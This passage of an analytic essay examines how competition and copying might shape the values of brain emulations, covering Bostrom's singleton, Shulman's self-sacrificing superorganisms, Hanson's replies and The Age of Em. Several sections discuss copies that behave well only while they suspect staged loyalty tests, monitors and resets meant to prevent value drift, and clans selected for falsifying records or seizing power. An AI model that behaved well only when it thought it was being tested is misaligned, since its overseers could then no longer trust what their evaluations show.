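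Alexander saw that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this process back, but expected technology to weaken all of them. He was most confident of this for societies of digital minds. His 2014 blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* argues that fierce competition, combined with the power to edit minds, "necessarily results in paring away everything not directly maximally economically productive". He expected love, family, art and hobbies to disappear, and quoted Bostrom's phrase "A Disneyland with no children", which describes a rich society with nobody conscious in it.

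"Necessarily" is too strong, because the conclusion assumes that everybody lives at the margin of survival, that editing is cheap and precise, and that every pleasure takes time or money. The chess player who rents her machine meets these conditions, but an owner with savings doesn't. The editing could still be crude. In his 2016 review, Alexander imagines employers who keep their workers on a permanent digital stimulant and control when each worker feels rewarded. Such workers would think only about the task and never want to think about anything else.

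*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%, as Alexander assumes. This is a good point about people whose characters stay the same, because a little goodwill can be enough to start a useful agreement. It is less reassuring about copies, because if the 5% of goodwill slows a clan's growth at all, more selfish clans will outgrow it. Goodwill survives only where it also benefits the clan, for example because others prefer to deal with people who have it.

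### The singleton, and what it costs

Bostrom did not think the bad outcomes were inevitable. One response would be to prevent fitness-maximisers from appearing. Error-checking could prevent accidental changes during copying, but minds also change as they learn and add new abilities, and a society that prevented this would stagnate. In any case, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and Bostrom could see no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

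He preferred to change the incentives. Society could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that they keep their share of the population without a ban on other minds. Suppose a fitness-maximiser earns $100 for every $80 that a eudaemonic agent earns, and each spends its income on copies. If one agent in ten is eudaemonic, a $2 tax on each of the others pays for an $18 subsidy to each eudaemonic agent, leaving everyone with $98. Officials would need a way to tell real enjoyment from pretence, because otherwise minds that only appear to enjoy life would also collect the subsidy and multiply.

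The tax also has to apply everywhere. The country in this example earns $98 a head, while a neighbour of only fitness-maximisers earns $100. If the two start equal in size, the neighbour will have 99.9% of the combined population after about 342 rounds of copying, or less than 29 years if a round takes a month. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might abandon its subsidy long before it fell behind.

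He concluded that only a *singleton* could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to its authority from outside or from within. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everybody helps to enforce. It could come about through treaties, perhaps after a series of disasters. (A tightly united group of copies might also grow into one, which Carl Shulman considered in 2010.)

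Bostrom acknowledges that the remedy could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. A singleton can protect leisure because it has no rivals and can put down any internal challenge, but for the same reasons nobody could remove it if its values were bad. Whoever controls it at the start could make their own values permanent, including any mistakes about which lives are worth protecting. Selection might also continue inside it if its rulers depend on officials and copy the ones who please them. Hanson has worried more recently about too little competition. On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless they find ways to adapt besides mass death and fragmentation. A singleton that made a serious mistake would have no neighbours to learn from.

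### Whether the descendants should have a say

Hanson also doubts that we should be so quick to condemn lives adapted to a harder world. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares his readers to parents considering disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. Such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their deepest values. Foragers often despised neighboring farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. He asks readers to find out what emulations would enjoy and take pride in, and how they would criticize us.

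Alexander accepts that our ancestors would be horrified by us, and that it is hard to object to people happily working eighteen hours a day on utilitarian grounds. He still thinks we may defend our own values, even if they are provincial and arbitrary. He suspects that people who approve of all future values in advance are picturing slightly more progressive versions of their own, and would reconsider if the future legalised rape.

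Hanson's advice to take the emulations' point of view is good in some cases. If work makes emulations eager and proud, our dislike of long hours may mostly reflect our own preferences. But the outsourced modules have no point of view to take. And an employer who controls a worker's sense of reward can make her enjoy anything, so her enthusiasm would be weak evidence that her life is good.

Bostrom's scenarios don't require anyone to be dishonest. If a thousand volunteers who love their families and their music were copied, most later copies might descend from the three who cared least about either. These copies could keep their contracts and never try to seize power, so employers could rely on them and the public would have no reason to fear them. Only the volunteers would have reason to feel let down, if they had hoped their successors would look after what they loved. Those successors could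 sincerely vote against a tax to protect music and family life. To prevent this, the volunteers would have to pass the tax early and protect it from later majorities, which would mean locking in their own values.

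## Shulman's 2010 case: groups of copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Bostrom's volunteers could lose what they loved because other clans outgrew theirs, or because their own copies changed. An owner can limit that change by stopping each copy before it has changed much and starting a fresh one from the saved state. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that copies who accept being stopped and replaced in this way would form intensely loyal groups, and that such groups would take over an unregulated economy. Shulman was then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

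Stopping copies early has costs, so it makes sense only if copies would otherwise grow apart.

### How far identical minds grow apart

Two copies of a person may already differ slightly by the evening after copying, if one has spent the day with a grateful client and the other with an abusive one. In 1994 Hanson expected that people who copied themselves at many different times would produce a "zoo" of more and less similar minds. Some clans might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. He also guessed that each member of a clan of a million would try hard to be different from the rest, even in its values. He based this guess on a claim that identical twins who live together differ much more than those who grow up apart.

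Research on twins contradicts this claim. The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart gave more than 100 sets of separated twins and triplets a week of psychological and physiological tests. According to *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), the identical twins among them were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as identical twins who had grown up together. Such comparisons are imprecise because separated twins are rare. For *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (1988), Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 217 identical pairs reared together but only 44 reared apart. Still, a difference as large as the one Hanson described should have shown up.

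Identical twins differ in personality even when they grow up together. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Personality Genomics* that genes account for 30–60% of the variation in personality. Sharing a home accounts for almost none. The remaining 40–70% comes from experiences that twins do not share, chance and errors in measuring personality. If genes are all that make identical twins alike, the typical gap between two of them is 63–84% of the gap between two strangers, because the gap is proportional to the square root of the remaining variation. Better measurement would lower these figures somewhat.

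Psychologists have had little success in finding the experiences that make twins differ. Plomin's *Nonshared environment* (2024) reviews three decades of attempts to explain why one twin develops psychological problems and the other does not. Measured differences in upbringing and circumstances explain only 1–2% of the variation in such problems. Plomin suspects that much of the rest is random noise inside the body, for instance in how a growing brain wires itself.

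Animal experiments can control upbringing far more tightly. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mothers and need no care, so researchers can give each its own tank on the day it is born. For *Born This Way* (2026), Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues filmed 107 of these fish for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for little of the variation in behaviour at first, but by the end they accounted for more than half of the variation in time spent near shelter. The scent of a predator in the water made some of the fish slower and keener to hide, but these fish differed from one another as much as those in clean water did.

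Some of the differences began before birth. Differences between mothers explained about 66% of the variation in the fish's swimming speed, but only about 2% of the variation in time spent near shelter. The effect on speed appeared even though all 13 mothers belonged to one clonal line and their own behaviour did not predict their daughters'. Plomin describes an experiment in which researchers split mouse embryos into identical twins and found that sharing a womb made the twins no more alike. So conditions before birth seem to matter more for some species and traits than for others.

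An earlier experiment bears on Hanson's guess about large clans. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) varied how much company young mollies had and found that this did not change how much the fish came to differ in behaviour. Fish presumably don't mind having many doubles, so this is weak evidence about people, but without the twin claim, little else supports Hanson's guess.

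Mice that live together come to behave differently from one another, and a likely reason is that small differences reinforce themselves. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* describes an experiment in which forty genetically identical mice shared a complex enclosure for months and developed markedly different habits of exploration. The mice that covered more of the enclosure also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming explained 20% of the variation in this growth. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports a similar experiment with 38 female mice over 12 weeks, in which some kept roaming widely while others settled into a smaller range. In the explanation given by *Selective increases in inter-individual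 variability in response to environmental enrichment*, behaviour changes the brain and the changed brain alters behaviour, so a slight initial difference can grow.

Competition may strengthen this effect. Matthew Zipple, Michael Sheehan and their colleagues at Cornell studied genetically identical mice living outdoors, where males fight over territory and females compete much less. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the males soon split into those with access to resources and those without, while the females did not. Zipple gives the example of a male who wins a fight over food by chance, grows a little bigger than his twin and is then more likely to win the next fight. *Genetically identical mice express alternative reproductive tactics depending on social conditions* describes a related field experiment by Zipple, Vogt and Sheehan, in which males who arrived after others had taken the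 territories failed to win any of their own. These males explored more, survived less well and had less access to females.

Copies of an adult mind would start out much more alike than any of these animals. Twins and cloned fish share genes but grow their brains separately, whereas copies would begin with identical adult brains. A computer can also reproduce its own noise, so two copies given the same inputs and random numbers would behave identically indefinitely. In practice they would have different jobs, and one might get a promotion that both wanted. The mouse experiments give some reason to expect such differences to compound. But nobody knows how fast the values of two identical adults would diverge, so an owner could not work out from existing research how often to replace a copy.

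### Work by the hour

Shulman uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In his 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to colonies of social insects and to the cells of a body.

The simplest advantage of a superorganism is that its members never have to work tired. An owner saves an emulation's state at regular intervals and finds out which saved state works best. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that state, ends it when the task is done and gives the machine to another fresh copy. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour. An emulation who works eight hours a day at an average of 70% of her best speed does the equivalent of 5.6 hours of peak work.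 A machine that runs only fresh copies could do nearly 24 hours of peak work a day, more than four times as much.

Longer jobs need an extra step. For example, an auditor has to read a company's books before she can check them, so one copy reads the books, the owner saves that copy's state, and every later copy starts from that state.

If the method ended one copy every hour, it would end 8,760 a year on a single machine. A worker who cared mainly about her own survival would prefer to escape, so the method needs workers who do not mind being ended.

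### Breeding better workers

Shulman expected larger gains from experiments on training. A clan could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, test them all, keep the best one as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

If 1,000 copies of a lawyer take different courses and their output afterwards varies with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of them will typically produce about 6.5% more than the average. The next 1,000 are copied from her, so they all start with her full advantage. If every round brought the same gain, ten rounds would nearly double the lawyer's output. The real gains would probably shrink, because the easiest improvements come first and some of the winners would just have been lucky in the test.

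Shulman also considered changes to the software that would imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He thought most of these would leave copies impaired or mentally ill. A few might make them more productive, and the experimenters could delete the failures. Some methods would work only on the quirks of one particular mind, so a clan that found them would keep an advantage its rivals could not copy.

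The research would have to pay for itself, and Shulman thought superorganisms would have an advantage here too. If improved workers multiplied freely, wages would fall until nothing was left to reward whoever made the improvements. Patents might help, but pirates would have an extraordinary incentive to steal workers. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers because they would want the group to profit. In the earlier example, Cleo's clan of lawyers needed an agreement to hold its fee at $99, but copies who cared only about the clan's income would hold it there without one.

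### Testing loyalty, and stopping in time

A saved state also lets an owner test a worker's loyalty on copies other than the one that gets the job. Shulman suggested putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch their software directly. An owner could offer a bribe to 10,000 copies of an accountant, each in a different setting, then delete them all and hire a fresh copy that has no memory of the tests. If none of the 10,000 took the money, the owner could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would take it in similar situations.

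By staging temptations, owners can learn more about a copy than any employer can learn about a human applicant. But the results hold only for situations like the staged ones, and the copies might guess that they are being tested, since anyone who agreed to become an emulation in such an economy would know that owners stage temptations. A copy that suspects a test has a reason to behave well whatever its character. Small bribes are easy to stage convincingly, but the chance to take over a government is not, so owners would learn little about how a copy would use great power.

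The tests also show only what the mind was like when the owner saved it. Shulman suggested that members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values shifted. An owner could find a suitable limit by running test copies for a day, a month or a year and seeing when their answers begin to change. Any number of workers could then have the same motives, however long the organisation lasted.

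### Who would accept this

People with quite different beliefs could make good members. Shulman starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention and character) rather than being the same person. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies.

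Shulman saw that agreeing with the first group would not be enough. In the survey's example, the copy continues from the person who entered the machine. A short-lived copy that has finished its task has no such successor, because the next worker starts from the old saved state and remembers nothing of the past hour. To accept deletion calmly, the copy must think that a very similar mind is as good as a continuation of itself. It may then regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a party, as in Hanson's comparison.

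Others might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman wrote that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions purely by their consequences might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good. Shulman expected the most successful candidates to combine productivity with some mixture of such beliefs and values.

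Training could then strengthen these attitudes, and even a fairly selfish person would have a reason to want it. Suppose Anna cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people, Beth and Clara. She cares about both equally, so she does best if each cares about the other as much as about herself. Otherwise they may fight and waste resources she meant them to share.

Workers earning a subsistence wage who refused to sacrifice themselves for the group could not afford to keep running. If superorganisms get four times as much work out of each machine and compete to sell it, an emulation who earned just enough to pay her $18,000 rent will earn $4,500. Even a 10% advantage would leave her unable to pay. Workers who own their hardware could keep running, but Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of the population of an unregulated market.

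Shulman accepted that governments might ban such groups, but a ban would have the same weakness as Bostrom's tax on fitness-maximisers, because countries without a ban would grow faster. The leading country might also spread its values by force.

### A war worth winning at any price

Shulman illustrates the military danger with two powers armed with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-concerned people would not want to strike, since each would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, he argues, the loss would be no worse than the deletions and replacements of an ordinary day, because it could quickly build new hardware and fill it with copies. Growing back from a tenth of its former size would take 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks in an economy that doubles every three weeks.

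This argument is persuasive about the lives but less so about the machines. Ordinary deletion frees a machine for the next worker, whereas the war destroys nine machines out of ten, a serious loss for a clan that wants to grow. The clan would also have to be sure that no third power was waiting to attack what remained. The example further assumes that the group's aims permit the war. Copies of a committed pacifist might all be ready to die for one another and still refuse to kill anyone, because readiness for sacrifice removes the fear of one's own death as a reason not to start a war but doesn't remove any moral reasons.

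### The same police officer everywhere

Shulman thought the ability to produce any number of copies with the same stable values could matter even more to governments than to employers. A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one saved mind and replace each copy after a short period of work. There might be one such officer for every other resident. He thought these officers could enforce a liberal democratic constitution and prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, or they could maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

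The technique works equally well for both because it preserves whatever is in the saved state. Officers who start every shift from that state cannot become corrupt over the years or gradually become ashamed of what they do. A human police force that has fired on a crowd may refuse to do it again, but these officers would not remember having done it.

Rival states could also use copies to check up on each other. In Shulman's scheme, each state in an alliance contributes copies to joint inspection teams, which monitor everyone for treaty breaches. Every inspector can raise the alarm independently. Messages are short and public so that nobody can hide codes in them, and inspectors are frequently reset to earlier saved versions so that they can't carry a country's secrets home. With enough members, such an alliance could become a singleton. Shulman concluded that superorganisms make the endless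 competition that Bostrom feared less likely, but a world government with bad values more likely.

Shulman therefore advised shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, because the character of a clan's first members would matter a great deal if a few clans were going to fill the world's armies and police forces.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog. He saw two arguments in the paper. The general one is that evolution favours ever larger groups with shared values, and the specific one is that emulations make such groups especially useful and easy to create.

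He objected to the general argument by pointing out that shared values are common on small scales and much rarer on large ones. Values are more alike among the parts of one brain than among the members of a family, and more alike within a team than within a nation. He doubted that a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it like a small file and installed wherever someone needs them. The values of a large system's parts shift as those parts adapt to their own circumstances, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of work. Even if sharing values more widely were worthwhile, he thought groups would become only somewhat larger than they are now, far short of the whole world.

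The comparison with families and nations is weaker for copies, because no nation has ever been able to fill its army with copies of one soldier. Copying a whole mind also copies its values, even if nobody knows where in the brain they are. But this produces agreement only within a clan. Shulman's path to a world government also requires clans with different values to make and keep treaties, and copying does not align their interests. Hanson is right that the paper does not establish that groups would grow to that size.

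He is also right that people can share values and still coordinate badly. Two copies who have not spoken may give the same client conflicting advice. Two identical egoists have the same character, but each puts its own survival first. A commenter under Hanson's post observed that a superorganism needs its members to value the group's needs, as its commanders state them, above their own lives, but they could disagree about almost everything else.

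Hanson's best objection is that copies who work at different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single central version will have workers who are good on average but worse at each job than specialists. It will also innovate less, because it throws away what its workers discover. Shulman's method of saving a new state after training partly meets this objection. But a copy that has spent three years learning a trade may also have changed in other ways, so the clan must test it again.

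Whether frequent resets are worthwhile depends on how many copies do the same job. If testing a new state takes 10,000 hours of copies' time, that is one hour per worker for a clan with 10,000 workers in the job, but more than a year of continuous running for a clan with only one. Frequent resets therefore suit large numbers of standard clerks, inspectors and police officers much better than scientists or negotiators, whose value lies in what they have learned from experience. In a note added to his post, Hanson accepted a similar point, that workers doing similar tasks would naturally be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. He saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

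He was also sceptical of breeding for loyalty, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, and pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility. He could be right, since a worker who never questions the group may be slow to notice its mistakes. But our ancestors never had exact copies of themselves, so evolution could not have selected for the loyalty between copies that Shulman proposes. Some people may take to it easily, and a whole clan could be copied from one of them.

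Finally, Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains without shared values. Farmers have long accepted that they could starve if their land did not feed them, and they did not need to love their competitors to do so. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to stay alive. Such agreements would favor people who accept these terms peacefully to some extent, but Hanson thought this would require much less than devotion to a superorganism. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying the same rights among their own members would take little extra effort.

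For ordinary work this seems right. An owner who controls the hardware can end a copy whether or not it still agrees, so the owner only needs workers who do their hour's work. The argument is less convincing when a copy could do serious damage in that hour, because threats of punishment would deter it no more than they deter a borrower about to lose its computer. If the copy has access to a client's money or to weapons, the owner will want one that wouldn't object to being ended even if it could. Contracts also need someone to enforce them. Shulman claimed that superorganisms have an advantage where law is weak, as in wars, in protecting trade secrets and among the police themselves, and Hanson's point about farmers doesn't address that claim.

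So the economy would probably contain fewer superorganisms than Shulman expected, since ordinary contracts would be enough for much of its work. Superorganisms would be most useful in jobs where many identical workers hold power over other people, and those are also the jobs where their values matter most to everyone else.

### What resetting cannot prevent

Resetting keeps the members of a clan alike, but it doesn't prevent selection between clans. Suppose owners reset two equally large clans of clerks every night. One clan refuses to falsify records. The other falsifies them when asked and grows 5% faster in each round of copying. After 60 rounds, the second clan makes up 95% of the clerks.

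Resets may even make this kind of selection more consistent, because each clan keeps the character that makes it grow or shrink. Without resets, some obliging clerks might develop scruples after a few years and some honest ones might lose theirs, which would blur the difference between the clans. Any fault the tests missed also stays in the saved state and appears in every copy.

Selection for self-sacrifice also doesn't determine what the copies sacrifice themselves for. Copies of a nurse who would die for her patients could form a superorganism, and so could copies of a fanatic. When competition is hard, however, a clan that gives resources to outsiders has less left for making new copies than one that keeps them. Outsiders might pay the nurses enough to make up for this. If they don't, the groups that spread will be those whose members are completely reliable to each other but reliable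 to outsiders only as long as it suits the group.

This limits what Shulman's advice can achieve. Careful testing could produce a decent first generation of emulations, and resets could keep them from changing, but neither would stop other people from copying less scrupulous minds. Shulman recognised that competition might produce a population with inhuman values before anyone managed to control it, so the carefully chosen clans would have to agree to limit copying while they were still numerous enough to enforce the limits.

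## The Age of Em: an economy of copies of the thousand most productive people

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016; revised 2018), published 22 years after Hanson's paper on uploads, describes a whole society of emulations in detail. Most of its members descend from about a thousand people, and Hanson tries to predict their personalities from research on productive workers today. He expects them to be hard-working, pleasant and honest. They are reliable mostly because they are good at their jobs, fairly old, and watched by their own clans, whereas Shulman's copies are reliable because they are devoted to their group.

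### A thousand clans

Hanson assumes that emulations arrive within about a century, that copying them is cheap, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond limited tweaks. Billions or perhaps trillions of emulations then live in a few hot, crowded cities. A typical one thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so the era may last only a year or two for humans but thousands of years for emulations. Humans can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments.

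Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Each clan goes by a single name, such as "John". Members of these clans know one another well and discriminate against rarer clans. Hanson ranks them with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects the first people scanned to be at the height of their careers, and later ones to be promising young people, who are better able to learn. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he gave the science journalist John Horgan a smaller figure, "a few hundred humans", and added that he was already too old to found a successful clan.

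Once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks are available, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running a copy. If that cost is $18,000 a year, as in the earlier examples, the best-paid workers might earn about $72,000. Bayesian Investor's blog review *The Age of Em* (2016) considers whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%, and interprets Hanson as hinting at 50%. The margin affects which personalities survive. If full-time work pays 50% more than the rent on her machine, the chess player can play for a third of her working time and still pay the rent. At 1%, she can play for about seven minutes in a twelve-hour day.

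At any moment, most emulations are short-lived copies. Their tasks often take about an hour, and by the close of the workday they end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. When the economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the book for Econlib in 2016, a reader asked why anyone would keep a copy running after it finished its task. Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

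Hanson still expects copies to see being ended as a kind of forgetting, and to accept it. In *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, *Reason*'s reviewer was not convinced, since every copy would be a fully aware mind, but noted that a copy given only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion.

Hanson offers this as one scenario among many, and told Horgan that it had at least a one percent chance of happening. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% whether or not they do.

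Hanson's assumption that emulations will arrive before any other human-level AI now looks like his weakest. He expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human level by then. He had informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they guessed 5–10% of the way. Alexander objected that Hanson ignored larger surveys of AI researchers and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientist when brain scanning would be ready. AI has since advanced much faster than the researchers' guesses implied, while nobody has yet emulated even a fly. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expects AI to dominate the economy, perhaps as brain emulations "but perhaps also in more alien forms". He presented the emulation scenario again in *The Age of EM* (Hanson 2026), a talk for the Foresight Institute in Puerto Rico. Much of his reasoning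 about who gets copied would also apply to trained imitations of productive people.

### From productive workers to personalities

Hanson told Horgan that emulations inherit the desires evolution gave humans, including desires that no longer serve any purpose. So rather than invent a new psychology for them, he asks what kinds of people do best at work today, and assumes that employers will mostly copy people like them. He concludes that emulations will tend to be smart, gritty, extraverted, conscientious and agreeable. They will be low in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Many will be religious, married and early risers. They will also be workaholics who spend perhaps twelve hours of every subjective day (a day as the copy experiences it) on the job.

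He derives other traits from the conditions in which emulations live. Since most of them will have at least fifty years of experience, he applies findings about older people to them. Since they will be poor, he expects them to share more of the values of farming societies, such as honour, order and respect for hierarchy. *The Age of Em* also describes them as honest, law-abiding, patient, grateful and politically savvy, and as more defiant of authority than we are when young.

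Hanson's reasons for expecting honesty have more to do with age and clan supervision than with productivity, and his summary of the relevant chapter does not include honesty among the traits he derives from productivity. This affects how long the honesty would last. Copies of an honest person start out honest, but copies who behave honestly because their clan is liable for them may stop if the law changes or the clan finds a way to avoid liability.

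A trait doesn't have to make people productive to spread through copying. If religious people happen to work better for some unrelated reason, employers who copy the best workers will still end up with a religious population, because a copy has all of the original person's traits. Marriage is a harder case, since copying a married worker doesn't copy the spouse. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams, but that would keep a couple together only if they work on the same team.

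In his review for Econlib, Caplan argues that Hanson's method undermines itself. Hanson often predicts that emulations will do something because humans usually do it, but he also says that owners will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. If owners picked the most robot-like people available, most of the book's detail would be wrong. This is a strong objection to Hanson's predictions about friendship or romance, which rest on how people in general behave. It is weaker against the traits he takes from productive workers, because there he does account for owners' selectivity. But studies of productive workers mostly compare good employees with mediocre ones, and the people Hanson expects to be copied are far more unusual than a good employee.

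### How far an extreme choice moves other traits

Suppose 10 billion people are alive when scanning begins, and owners pick the 1,000 who score highest on some measure of productivity, or one person in ten million. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the lowest scorer in this group is about 5.2 standard deviations above the population's mean, and the group averages about 5.4. (The standard deviation measures spread; about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean.) By comparison, an employer who hires the best tenth of applicants gets workers who average only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Picking 300 people instead of 1,000 would raise the group's average only to about 5.6, so Hanson's choice between a thousand and a few hundred makes little difference here.

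Other traits move too, in proportion to their correlation with productivity. The correlation, *r*, is 0 if a trait has no linear relation to productivity and 1 if the two always rise together exactly:

average shift in the trait = *r* × average shift in productivity

Correlations between 0.1 and 0.4 are common in psychology. With a correlation of 0.2, the trait shifts by 0.2 × 5.4, or about 1.1 standard deviations. An employer who hires the best tenth shifts the same trait by only about 0.35 standard deviations, which few people in the firm would notice.

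| Correlation with productivity | Average shift, in standard deviations | Where the average original would rank today | Share of originals who would be in today's top 1% for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 61st percentile | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70th percentile | 4% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 86th percentile | 10% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 98th percentile | 43% |

The formula applies equally to good and bad traits. If conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, the average original is more conscientious than 86% of people today. If a willingness to take credit for other people's work has the same weak correlation, it rises just as much, and a tenth of the originals are as bad in this respect as the worst 1% of people today. A firm could easily miss a correlation of that size among its own staff, because ordinary hiring magnifies it so little.

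The originals would also differ from one another on such a trait almost as much as other people do. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between honesty and productivity, about 140 of the thousand originals (14%) would be less honest than the average person today.

These figures could be wrong. A bell curve that fits ordinary workers may not fit the best one in ten million, and nobody has measured enough such people to check. A correlation found among ordinary workers may not hold at the top either. If honesty and productivity go together only because firms dismiss thieves, then very honest workers are no more productive than fairly honest ones, and we can conclude only that the top thousand have not been caught stealing. Conversely, a harmful trait such as ruthlessness might be useless to a clerk but help a few people reach the very top.

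Owners also have to choose from people who are willing to be scanned. If only a million people volunteer, and they are otherwise typical, the most productive thousand average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. A trait that correlates 0.2 with productivity then shifts by about 0.7 standard deviations. But whatever makes people volunteer for a destructive scan could matter more than any of these shifts.

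Owners also can't observe productivity directly. They have to use a measure of it, such as sales, test results or reputation, and the formula applies to a trait's correlation with that measure. If they go by reputation, they will choose some people who only seem very good at their jobs, and self-promotion will spread along with skill.

With so few founders, individual quirks can also make averages a poor guide. If all thousand clans are the same size, chance in who was chosen typically moves the population's average on a trait by only about 0.03 standard deviations. But if five clans each grow to a tenth of the population and the other 995 share the remaining half, chance typically moves the average by about 0.2, as much as if there were only twenty equal clans. Hanson briefly considers a variation with many more viable clans, which would reduce this problem, though it could still be acute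 within one occupation. If copies of a single man run the whole tax office, the average honesty of the thousand founders is a poor guide to whether he takes bribes.

### Clans that police their own members

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson relies on law and reputation as well as good character. The law holds clans liable for their members, as he had suggested in 1994, and each clan regulates its members' behaviour to protect its reputation. He thinks this would make emulations pretty trustworthy.

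A shared name makes this pressure much stronger than it would be for a human family. When one John cheats a customer, everyone learns something about all the other Johns, because they have the same character and much the same memories, whereas a plumber who cheats a customer reveals almost nothing about his brother. Suppose there are a million Johns, each earning $25,000 a year, and one of them steals $1 million from a client. If other clients respond by paying the Johns just 0.1% less, the clan loses $25 million a year, before it pays any damages.

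The clan would be well placed to prevent such thefts. It could draw on the experience of millions of similar copies to advise its members, perhaps through a voice in their heads. Hanson also expects clans to buy shares in the firms where their members work, which would give members more reason to be useful to the firm and less reason to game its evaluations.

But the clan would also pay up to $25 million to keep the theft secret. It could repay the client several times over in return for silence and still come out ahead. A clan's spotless reputation may therefore mean that its members are honest or that it is good at settling quietly.

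Reputation also mainly protects the people whose business the clan needs. If a John helps a chemical firm dump waste without getting caught, people living downstream may think worse of the Johns, but other chemical firms may be more eager to hire them. Liability could correct this if the victims find out who harmed them and can take the clan to court. Even then, a clan can't pay more than it owns. Liability therefore works best for thefts and broken contracts. It is a weak deterrent against a coup, after which the clan might control the courts.

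This part of the forecast assumes that emulations would adopt a good system of liability. Alexander complains that Hanson often predicts whichever institution he considers most efficient, on the assumption that competition will favour it. Alexander compares this with a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, who expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q. By Alexander's count, only eight of Watkins' 28 predictions were even somewhat correct. Clan liability may be efficient, but the largest clans would have the most to lose from it and perhaps the most influence over the law.

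### Suspected tests and old age

Hanson's emulations agree to be tested in simulations that they cannot tell from real life. When anything odd happens, they suspect a simulation. This spoils the test as evidence of their character, but Hanson regards the suspicion as useful because it makes them especially loyal in the situations where an employer would worry most.

If nine out of ten corrupt offers were staged, and a copy lost $50,000 for accepting a staged one, accepting would pay on average only if the bribe were more than $450,000. This threat would deter dishonest copies too. But a bribe of $50 million would tempt a copy unless about 999 in every 1,000 offers of that size were staged. A short-lived copy would not have $50,000 to lose, so its clan would have to pay the penalty.

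This kind of reliability lasts only while copies are unsure whether an opportunity is real. A copy that became certain it was real would lose its reason for restraint.

Hanson also makes an argument from age that does not depend on surveillance. He expects most working emulations to be near their most productive age, which he puts between 50 and a few hundred years of experience. Older people lie less, commit fewer crimes, and are more agreeable and conscientious than younger people. Hanson extends these findings to emulations, some of which would be older than any human has ever been.

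This is reasonable for a mind with sixty years' experience but a guess for one with two hundred. Some of the change may also come from older people's circumstances, since someone with a pension and a settled reputation has little to gain from a lie. A copy with seventy years' experience that has to win its next contract to pay for its hardware could have more to gain. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible as they age, which might keep an honest worker honest but would also make a bad habit harder to correct.

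### Flattery, power and favouritism

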